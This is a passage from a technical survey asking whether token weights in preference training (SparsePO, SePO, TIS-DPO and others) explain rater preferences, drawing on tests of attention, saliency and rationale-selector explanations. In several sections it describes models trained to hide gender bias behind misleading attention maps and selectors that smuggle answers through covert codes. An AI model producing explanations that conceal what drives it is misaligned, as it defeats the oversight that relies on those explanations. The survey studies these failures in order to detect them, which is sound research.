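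Saini and colleagues compared several training methods on the same kind of data, labelled by ArmoRM. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are again corrected for length. SparsePO learns its mask from the preference loss. The last column is the frequency mask's lead over SparsePO divided by the combined uncertainty of the two results.

| Model and benchmark | Plain DPO | SePO | SparsePO | Frequency-hard DPO | Lead over SparsePO / uncertainty |
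|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 49.72 ± 0.65 | 50.60 ± 0.68 | 51.10 ± 0.63 | 52.78 ± 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 52.1 ± 0.65 | 52.3 ± 0.65 | 52.6 ± 0.51 | 53.4 ± 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.43 ± 0.72 | 50.70 ± 0.69 | 51.40 ± 0.67 | 53.06 ± 0.63 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 34.9 ± 0.68 | 35.1 ± 0.72 | 35.4 ± 0.59 | 36.5 ± 0.48 | 1.4 |

The frequency mask comes first in every row, and also on MT-Bench and on a separate reward model's scores. Most of its leads over SparsePO are less than twice the combined uncertainty, so it is safe to conclude only that it does at least as well. Saini and colleagues don't specify what kind of uncertainty they report. If it covers only the choice of test questions, differences between training runs would add to it. SparsePO and SePO are hardly distinguishable from plain DPO here. Their largest lead over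 it is about one and a half times the uncertainty, though their inventors might have tuned them better.

The gain also depends on exactly where the cutoff lies. These are results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2:

| Tokens removed from the loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 50.43% |
| About 25 most common | 48.15% |
| About 50 most common | 53.06% |
| About 100 most common | 42.70% |
| 50 random tokens from the vocabulary | 50.18% |

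Removing 25 common words made the model worse than plain DPO. If common words merely diluted the signal, removing these should have brought part of the benefit. Saini and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict this pattern, though some of it may be chance, since the figures are reported without uncertainties.

The random mask is a weak control because a random entry in the vocabulary is usually a rare token. Saini and colleagues found that, in the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, the 52 tokens above their cutoff made up 37.6 percent of the response text, and it took about 21,000 random tokens on average to cover as much. At that rate, 50 random tokens cover about 0.1 percent of the text, so training with this mask is nearly the same as plain DPO. They compared the larger random masks by counting words and didn't train models with them.

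*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes another mask whose rule doesn't use the preference labels. It keeps each token whose probability under the current model is below the average for its response, so the labels affect which tokens are kept only through their effect on the model being trained. The rule is a shortcut for finding the tokens with large gradients. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the method did better than methods that train on all tokens equally. The gain may come simply from training on the tokens the model learns most from, regardless of why the rater preferred one response.

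### What better training can prove

The frequency mask doesn't use the labels, so it can't encode which response a rater preferred or why. Yet it improved training at least as much as SparsePO's learned mask and SePO's selection. Better training is therefore not evidence that a mask explains the preference. Huang and colleagues also report gains on the same benchmarks with a judge's attention weights, which they compute without the labels, though those weights might correlate with the raters' reasons.

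Learned masks may still contain information about preferences. Two masks can improve training for different reasons, and SparsePO's mask may have selected some words that mattered to raters.

Defenders of the weights can point to the losses. If the weights were arbitrary, replacing them should make little difference, but safety fell by 22 points with equal weights in TIS-DPO, and SePO models with weak oracles ended up worse than they began. TIS-DPO offers two further results in support. When the log-ratios came from instructions to be harmless or harmful, and not from models trained on the labels, the gain nearly vanished. On the model Mistral-7B, that version gave 80.1 percent safe responses, compared with 81.2 for plain DPO and 98.7 for the version with two DPO runs. (The corresponding LLaMA2 results are less reliable, because eight of the ten figures are identical to those of another method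 in the table.)

The other result comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 20 percent of the training pairs. Safety fell by 9.2 points with plain DPO but only 3.5 with TIS-DPO. The formula may explain the difference. If a good word has a log-ratio of 1 and appears in a response wrongly marked as rejected, its weight is 0.37, so training pushes the model away from it only weakly. The weights can reduce the effect of wrong labels in this way only if they contain information about which words generally belong to preferred responses.

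This reply shows that token weights aren't arbitrary, but it defends the heat map less well, because the size of a drop in performance doesn't show what kind of information was lost. Frequency-hard DPO lost more than 10 points when the number of masked tokens rose from 50 to 100, although neither mask contains any information about preferences. In TIS-DPO, the information does come from the labels, but it is about the dataset as a whole, not a particular rater's choice.

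Two experiments would separate these possibilities. The first is to estimate the TIS-DPO weights from models trained on shuffled labels and use them to train a model on the correct labels. If most of the gain remained, it would not depend on preference information in the weights. The second is to swap weights between words that are equally common, equally probable and equally typical of chosen responses, which would break only the link between the weights and the individual rater's reason. If the models trained just as well, the weights could be useful for training without identifying the words that decided each choice.

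## How attention and saliency explanations fared under test

Before token weights existed, people displayed other numbers from inside neural networks as heat maps and read them as explanations. The best known are attention weights and saliency maps. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested both with experiments that have not yet been run on most token-weighting methods. Most of these experiments have a counterpart for token weights, but the results don't carry over directly, because attention and saliency are meant to explain one prediction by a finished model, while a token weight is part of the training procedure.

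### Comparing, shuffling and replacing attention weights

The models in the early attention tests were much smaller than today's language models, and most used attention only once, near the end. The network computes a hidden state for each word. The attention layer gives each state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the weighted states. A final layer uses that sum to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. Many researchers coloured the words by weight, darker for higher weights, and treated the dark words as the reason for the prediction.

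In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading on film reviews, news, hospital notes and several other kinds of text. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, so each word's hidden state also contains information about the words around it. For comparison, they trained simpler models in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

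They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ), which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Texts | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM |
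|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Negative sentences from film reviews | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Newsgroup posts on baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital notes on acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the hidden states cause the low correlations for the BiLSTM. Each attention weight applies to a hidden state that may hold information from the whole text, but the heat map shows that weight on a single word. They don't treat gradients or deletion as ground truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to the correlation. But the same noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally higher.

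To run this check on token weights, one could delete each word of a response, record the change in a reward model's score, and compare the changes with the weights. Saini and colleagues deleted whole groups of tokens in this way, but no word-by-word comparison seems to have been published.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times without changing the hidden states. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had received much of the weight. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words identify the disease.

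Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). In one example, a reviewer wrote "what a waste of time". The original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01, clearly negative, in both cases. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one as the explanation is misleading.

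Shuffling token weights takes more work because the weights act during training, so each shuffle requires a new training run. The closest existing tests are the TIS-DPO and GAW-PO experiments with random weights, which made the trained models worse. However, those experiments drew new weights. Moving the existing weights to other words in the same response would preserve their sizes and test only their placement. The counterpart of the search would be to find a very different mask with the same loss, train with it, and compare the resulting models. The algebra allows such masks, but nobody seems to have published either experiment.

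### Erasing the words with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states represent. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

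The recurrent models with attention over sentences kept their original decision in 84 to 90 percent of texts, both when the most heavily weighted sentence was erased and when a random one was. In about 8 to 12 percent, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the decision but erasing the random one did not. This is partly because texts can be redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

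To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased hidden states in order of attention weight, largest first, until the decision changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. AttentionPO takes its weights from the last layer of a deep model, after much mixing, so the poorer results from models with mixing are the relevant ones.

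One could apply the same procedure to token weights by removing tokens from the training loss, heaviest first, until preference training no longer improved the model. Good weights should require fewer removals than a rival ranking. The SePO experiments varied the share of tokens in the loss but never removed the tokens that the oracle ranked highest.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace did not show that any real model would produce the alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. The average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a heat map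 can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

They therefore trained a complete second model, an adversary, to imitate the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. But for the same amount of change in predictions, the adversaries' attention differed less from the original than the attention Jain and Wallace had altered by hand.

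Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple classifier that processes each word on its own and made it combine the words with weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Film reviews | Review sentences | Anemia notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
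| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.920 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the adversary's weights hurt performance on two. This is good evidence that the original weights were not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the first model relied on the words it weighted heavily, because the table shows how a different classifier performed with those weights. The same caveat applies to SePO, in which a small model picks tokens for a larger one.

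Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran a simpler check that is easy to apply to token weights. When they replaced attention with equal weights, the F1 score on news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded the news datasets from the debate, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For token weights, the equal-weight baseline is plain DPO, which most papers include. SparsePO and SePO barely improved on plain DPO in Saini and colleagues' comparison, so by this standard their masks had little to explain there.

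The other check was to train the same model eight times from different random starting points. For notes on patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied so much between runs that a large difference from an adversary's weights meant little. Repeated runs of SparsePO would show how much of its heat map is due to chance. One could also train an adversarial mask, using a loss term that pushes it away from the original mask. Neither experiment seems to have published results.

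### Attention trained to mislead

The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use heat maps to detect bias comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. The method adds a penalty to the loss,

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words),

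which is zero when those words get no attention and grows as their share approaches 1.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link between gender and occupation by removing most of the female surgeons and other male physicians. A BiLSTM classified 96.4 percent of the biographies correctly, with half its attention on words that reveal gender. Training with the penalty cut that share to less than 0.1 percent without changing the accuracy. A model trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3 percent, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

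In a second task, where the answer depended entirely on pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 percent of the texts correctly, because its hidden states had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model without such connections had compensated for the low attention during training by making the pronouns' vectors longer, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent. The method was less successful in a sentiment task, where the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy as the attention fell, while the larger BERT model kept both its accuracy and its misleading heat map.

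Three graduate students then looked at heat maps for 50 biographies from each model. They judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, not far below the 3.00 they gave the original maps. Three people are a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

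The equivalent test for token weights is to give a set of words zero weight and see whether the model learns the preference for them anyway. If raters prefer apologies, for example, one could mask every apology in the training data and check whether the trained model apologises more. The masking experiments in the previous section report overall scores, which don't show whether this happens.

Attention weights can also mislead without any manipulation, because they have no sign. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the word or image region with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if that part supported it. With raw attention, the model became more confident in 31 percent of cases on business reviews, 28 percent on news and 40 percent on questions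 about images. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which do have a sign, reduced these figures to 2, 3 and 6 percent.

Token weights are positive or zero in all the methods covered here, and whether training makes a token more or less likely depends only on whether the response was chosen or rejected. A word with a large weight in a chosen response may therefore have counted against that response. Deleting one word at a time and rescoring the response would reveal such cases without new training, as long as one records whether the score rises or falls.

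### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised a similar challenge to saliency maps in image recognition a year before the attention debate, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

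Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the parameters were randomized. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using the network or the labels. They can look sensible because a person would also look at the outline of a bird.

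Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this method, the results depended on how they displayed them. The shape of the bird was still visible after they scrambled several layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they used absolute values, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs. TI-DPO also takes absolute values of its gradients, so a heat map of its weights could hide the same kind of change.

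For token weights, the equivalent test is to shuffle the preference labels at random, retrain, and compute the weights again. Frequency-hard DPO and AttentionPO would fail because their weights don't use the labels and so would stay exactly the same. The outcome is unknown for TIS-DPO, SparsePO and Se-DPO, none of which seems to have been tested this way. Liu and colleagues swapped 20 percent of the labels for TIS-DPO, but they measured the trained model's safety, not the change in the weights. The shuffle would have to be random, because swapping every label leaves most TIS-DPO weights unchanged.

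If "unethical" stayed dark after random shuffling, its colour would come from the text, not from anyone's preference. Scrambling the reference model that AttentionPO and SparsePO use to compute their weights would also show how much of the map depends on what that model has learned. There seem to be no published results for this test either.

### Removing features and retraining

A map can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested the accuracy of saliency methods more directly in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using a procedure called remove-and-retrain. They ranked the pixels of every image by a saliency method, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour in both training and test images, and trained a network from scratch. If the method had found the informative pixels, the retrained network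 should do badly.

A network trained on complete images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right 76.68 percent of the time. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to about 0.5 percent. A network retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar to the first network, not because they had lost information.

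After retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often did worse. Plain gradients had passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can be sensitive to the model and its labels and still rank pixels no better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of an image, did far better than the random ranking.

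Remove-and-retrain has its own weaknesses. Accuracy may not fall if the remaining pixels repeat the missing information, and the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark gives blurry maps better scores, which may explain part of the averaging methods' lead.

Applying the procedure to token weights would mean training one model without the most heavily weighted tokens and another without equally common random tokens, then comparing the two. SePO and Frequency-hard DPO instead train on the tokens they select as important. Hooker and colleagues also tested this version, called keep-and-retrain, and found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. Good results from training on the selected tokens are therefore weak evidence that the selection was right. No published work on token weights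 seems to have used the removal version.

Saini and colleagues deleted tokens and ran a reward model on the remaining text, but they didn't retrain the model on shortened text. Part of the drop in agreement could therefore come from the shortened text being unlike the training data, as happened with the damaged images.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2024, prove a limit on a large family of attribution methods. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

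- A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a blank image or the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the example, and that the baseline includes values in that range but outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that, for each behaviour under consideration, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption.

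Suppose someone has to use the attribution scores alone to decide between two ways the output might respond to small changes in the feature, such as rising or falling. By the theorem, the guaranteed rates of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1. Random guessing also achieves a total of 1, so the scores guarantee no better than guessing.

Two made-up models, each with one feature, show why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at the example minus the output at the baseline. Suppose both models output 2 when the feature is 0 (the baseline) and 5 when it is 1 (the example), so the score is 3 in both. The first model's output rises steadily from 2 to 5 and keeps rising past the example. The second model's output climbs to 6 when the feature is 0.8, then falls to 5 at the example and is still falling there. Raising the feature slightly above 1 would therefore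 increase the first model's output and decrease the second's.

The theorem concerns guarantees over every model in the class, so it doesn't imply that each attribution is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. For small enough changes, plain gradients provably show correctly whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

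They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a sensitive model more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

Later work suggests the problem is worse for features that occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in the language Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. Words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" often appear together in refusals, so a learned mask could have a similar problem.

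None of these theorems applies directly to token weights, which are not attributions of a trained model's output. Implicit token rewards are closer to such attributions, since they add up to the implicit reward of the whole response, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable theorem for them. The method of proof is still useful, which is to find two cases that produce the same scores but differ in what one wants to know. For the frequency mask, a dataset and a copy with every label swapped are such a pair.

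### Attention in large language models

Most of the models in the 2019 tests had only one or two attention layers, and BERT had 12. Large language models have dozens, each with many heads. Few researchers now defend a simple heat map of attention as a full explanation, and even Huang and colleagues, who train with attention weights, do not assume that attention is interpretable. Recent tests on language models are small, but they also suggest that attention heat maps are not a full explanation.

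*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. It measures attention as the model either writes or avoids the word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both. An attention heat map would therefore have looked almost the same whether the model failed or succeeded.

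*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention a model gave to five kinds of inserted message with what the model did next. The kind that got the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect got a middling amount. Messages with more surprising wording got more attention. The comparison rests on 36 matched cases. Both papers also average over attention heads, which could hide a single head that did affect behaviour.

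A similar study of token weights could compare preference pairs that the model learned to rank correctly with pairs that it still got wrong after training. If the heat maps of the weights looked alike in both groups, the weights would be a poor guide to what the model learned. The study could use existing methods and would need only the weights and the trained model, but no one seems to have published one.

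### How token weights differ

Defenders of token weights can fairly reply that much of this criticism applies to a different kind of claim. An attention map or a saliency map is supposed to explain a prediction, and that explanation can be wrong. A token weight multiplies the token's term in the training gradient. If the weight of "closed" is 2, its term was twice as large as it would have been with a weight of 1 and the same gap, and no experiment could show otherwise.

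The reply makes the argument from alternative weights much weaker, at least for methods that fix their weights in advance. A different mask might have trained an equally good model, but the developers did not use it. The argument is stronger against learned masks such as SparsePO's when someone presents them as revealing something about the preference, because if a very different mask would have worked as well, the data did not single out the highlighted words.

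Token weights have also done better than attention in one kind of test, in which researchers change the weights and check whether the results change. Shuffling the attention weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, while replacing the TIS-DPO weights with equal ones made the trained model clearly less safe.

But attention weights are also a true record of one step. When the attention layer gives "waste" a weight of 0.5, half of the weight in the sum goes to the hidden state at that position. The explanation failed at the step from the hidden state to the word, because hidden states mix information from many words. Token weights have the same problem between the loss and the model, because all tokens share the network's parameters, so raising or lowering one token's probability changes the probabilities of others. In the attention experiments, the heat maps were most reliable in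 models that did not mix information between words, but language models have no comparable setting in which each token has its own parameters.

Token weights are also further removed than attention from what they are meant to explain. Attention maps at least came from the same network as the predictions they were meant to explain. Token weights are a setting in the loss, but the claims made for them concern a model's behaviour after thousands of updates, or the reasons of a rater who was never part of the computation. Yang and colleagues make such a claim when they say the weights would make the source of a bias detectable. In the biographies, a heat map hid a gender bias because Pruthi and colleagues had trained it to. A frequency mask could hide one by accident if "he" and "she" were common enough in the training data to get a weight of zero.

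## Models trained to select their own evidence

SparsePO trains its mask and the language model on the same loss, whereas an attention or saliency map usually describes a network that was trained without the map. The closest precedent is a type of text classifier made of two networks. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers call the selected words a rationale and present them as the reason for the prediction.

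### How the selector learns

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews whose writers had rated the beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. The training data didn't mark which words mattered. The loss for one review was

loss = squared error of the predicted rating + λ1 × number of selected words + λ2 × number of switches between selected and unselected words.

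The first term favours words that are enough to predict the rating, the second favours short selections, and the third favours phrases. A four-word phrase in the middle of a review causes two switches, while four isolated words cause eight. Since each word is either selected or not, gradients can't pass through the choice. The selector therefore gives each word a probability. Training then samples a few selections and makes those with a low loss more likely.

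Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, found a way to train the selector with ordinary gradients. Their method draws each word's mask value from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. With their example settings, a word gets exactly 0 about 16 percent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 percent. The expected share of selected words has an exact formula, so researchers can set a target for it. A penalty grows during training while the selector picks more words than the target and shrinks when it picks fewer.

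People had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews described each quality. The table gives precision, the share of selected words that came from the sentences marked for that quality. Each method selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for the other two qualities.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the most attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
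| Lei and colleagues | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

This is a better check against human judgement than any published for token weights, but it counts a highlighted comma as a success if the comma is in the right sentence. The researchers set the amount of highlighted text, so it doesn't show how many words mattered.

Unlike attention, these classifiers guarantee that unselected words can't directly affect the predictor's output, because the predictor never receives them. Those words can still affect the output indirectly through the selector, which processes the whole text.

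### When the choice of words carries the answer

Suppose every film review in a dataset contains at least one comma and one full stop, and half the reviews are positive. The selector could work out the sentiment from the whole review, then pass the predictor only a full stop if the review is positive and only a comma if it is negative. The predictor would soon learn this code. For the review "The plot drags, and the jokes fall flat.", it would correctly predict negative, and the highlighted evidence would be a comma.

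The loss is lower for this code than for an honest selection. In this made-up example, each selected word adds 0.05 to the total loss, and the prediction loss is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label.

| Selected text | Probability of "negative" | Prediction loss | Cost of selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drags", "fall flat" | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| The comma | 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.080 |

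Training would favor the code even if both selections predicted equally well, because the code needs only one token. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this problem, label leakage, as occurring when knowing which selector made the selection changes the probability of the label. Here, 50 percent of reviews that contain a comma are negative, but when this selector picks the comma, about 97 percent are.

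Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such codes are optimal under fairly general conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature adds to the penalty, the best selector picks at most one feature per example. They also tested several methods on images of handwritten digits. To detect codes, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels removed at random. Random selections carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator could not learn a selector's code.

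| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, selecting one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, an accuracy of 11.4 percent is close to chance. L2X's selector had classified the digit and encoded the answer in the position of one pixel. REAL-X, the remedy Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor on random selections too, so the selector has to choose pixels that are informative in themselves.

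They also proved that jointly trained selectors tend to leave out features that only determine which other features matter. For example, a blood test might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can pick the scan or the X-ray without picking the blood test, and the predictor can infer from that choice which kind of case it is. In artificial data with one such feature, the joint methods selected it in 24 to 62 percent of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to cases where only the range a feature falls in matters, such as whether it is negative, and shows that L2X and INVASE can leak there too.

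The evidence from text is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the words it selected, without seeing the words themselves. For the design by Lei and colleagues, the classifier guessed correctly for 69.1 percent of film reviews, where chance is 50 percent, and for 41.4 percent of news articles, where chance is 25 percent. They also tried to guess the decision from counts of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar features. On the news articles, these guesses were correct 46.8 percent of the time using counts from the selected text and 41.4 percent using counts from the full text.

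They point out that this doesn't prove the predictor used these signals. A pattern of positions can be informative for innocent reasons, such as reviewers tending to put praise at the end. FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, also scored above chance on film reviews, at 54.2 percent.

A selection can also mislead when it looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on only "disappointed", from which the predictor reaches the same answer. The selection correctly shows what the predictor received, but readers will assume that "disappointed" was the reason for the decision. The paper calls such assumptions social attribution, meaning the intentions that people read into a process. It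 proposes predicting from the full text first, then selecting words and checking that they lead to the same prediction. The words then support the decision without being presented as its whole basis.

### When training settles on the wrong words

The two networks can also get stuck on a poor selection without any code. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain this with a two-sentence text in which the first sentence is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination.

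| | Predictor has learned from sentence 1 | Predictor has learned from sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If training starts with sentence 2, the predictor adapts to it and the loss falls to 2. Switching only the selector to sentence 1 would raise the loss to 10, because the predictor has never learned from that sentence. Switching only the predictor would raise it to 20. Neither network can reach the better solution alone. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking. They prove that it arises in general because, once the predictor has adapted as well as it can, the loss is concave in the selection probabilities. The loss from mixing two selections is then never lower than the average of their separate losses, so always picking the worse sentence can be a stable end point.

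They deliberately caused the problem in beer reviews by adding a comma or a full stop at the start. The comma usually marked positive reviews and the full stop negative ones. Unlike in the made-up code above, the punctuation was a real clue to the label, though weaker than the relevant sentence. The table shows how often each method selected the first sentence, which contained the right evidence in at most 0.5 percent of the test reviews.

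| How often the punctuation matched the label | Aroma, standard design | Aroma, A2R | Palate, standard design | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| 75% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 29.8% | 100.0% | 29.6% |

Accuracy did little to reveal the bad selections. On aroma, the standard design was right 84.7 percent of the time in the first row and 83.3 percent in the last, when almost every selection was wrong. A2R, the proposed remedy, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, weighted by soft attention, and trains the selector through it. This helps in some cases, but when the researchers first trained the predictor on opening sentences alone for 20 passes over the data, A2R still picked the opening sentence in 97.0 percent of palate reviews.

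Newer work still treats this as an open problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) analyses why selectors built on pretrained models also fail in these ways. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) examines a related failure, in which the predictor relies on trivial patterns, and attributes it to spurious correlations that can arise even in clean data.

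In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that the selection had narrowed after about 100 passes over the beer data, changing by only about two words from one training step to the next. On some hotel reviews, the trained predictor did worse with the words people had marked than with the selector's own choice, presumably because it had rarely been given the marked ones. Training the predictor on random selections, much as REAL-X does, failed completely on the beer reviews. These selections were much sparser than REAL-X's, which keep half the features, and more than 80 percent of the words in a review were irrelevant to the rating. Swapping 30 percent of the selected words for random others during training worked better, raising the overlap with human marks (F1) from 51.2 to 59.9 for beer palate, but only from 46.8 to 48.0 for hotel service.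 The swaps should also make a code based on a single comma less reliable, though the paper doesn't test for codes.

### Which failures carry over to SparsePO

SparsePO also trains a mask and a model together, without marked words. But its mask only multiplies terms in the loss. The language model never receives the mask and can't decode it, so the comma code can't work in its original form. The model also receives every token of the response whatever the mask contains, so SparsePO lacks the guarantee that select-then-predict models offer.

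The mask itself could also leak the label by separating the two responses. Suppose training has made every comma more likely and every full stop less likely, with log-ratios of 1 and −1, and each response contains one comma and one full stop. The mask takes the reference model's hidden states as input, and these can carry information about whether the text so far sounds positive. The mask could then keep the comma in positive reviews and the full stop in negative ones.

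| Response | Comma, log-ratio × weight | Full stop, log-ratio × weight | Weighted sum | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (positive) | 1 × 1 | −1 × 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected (negative) | 1 × 0 | −1 × 1 | −1 | 0 |

If β is 1 and the KL term is left out, the mask lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. But the language model has learned only to change its punctuation, and without the mask it doesn't favour the positive review.

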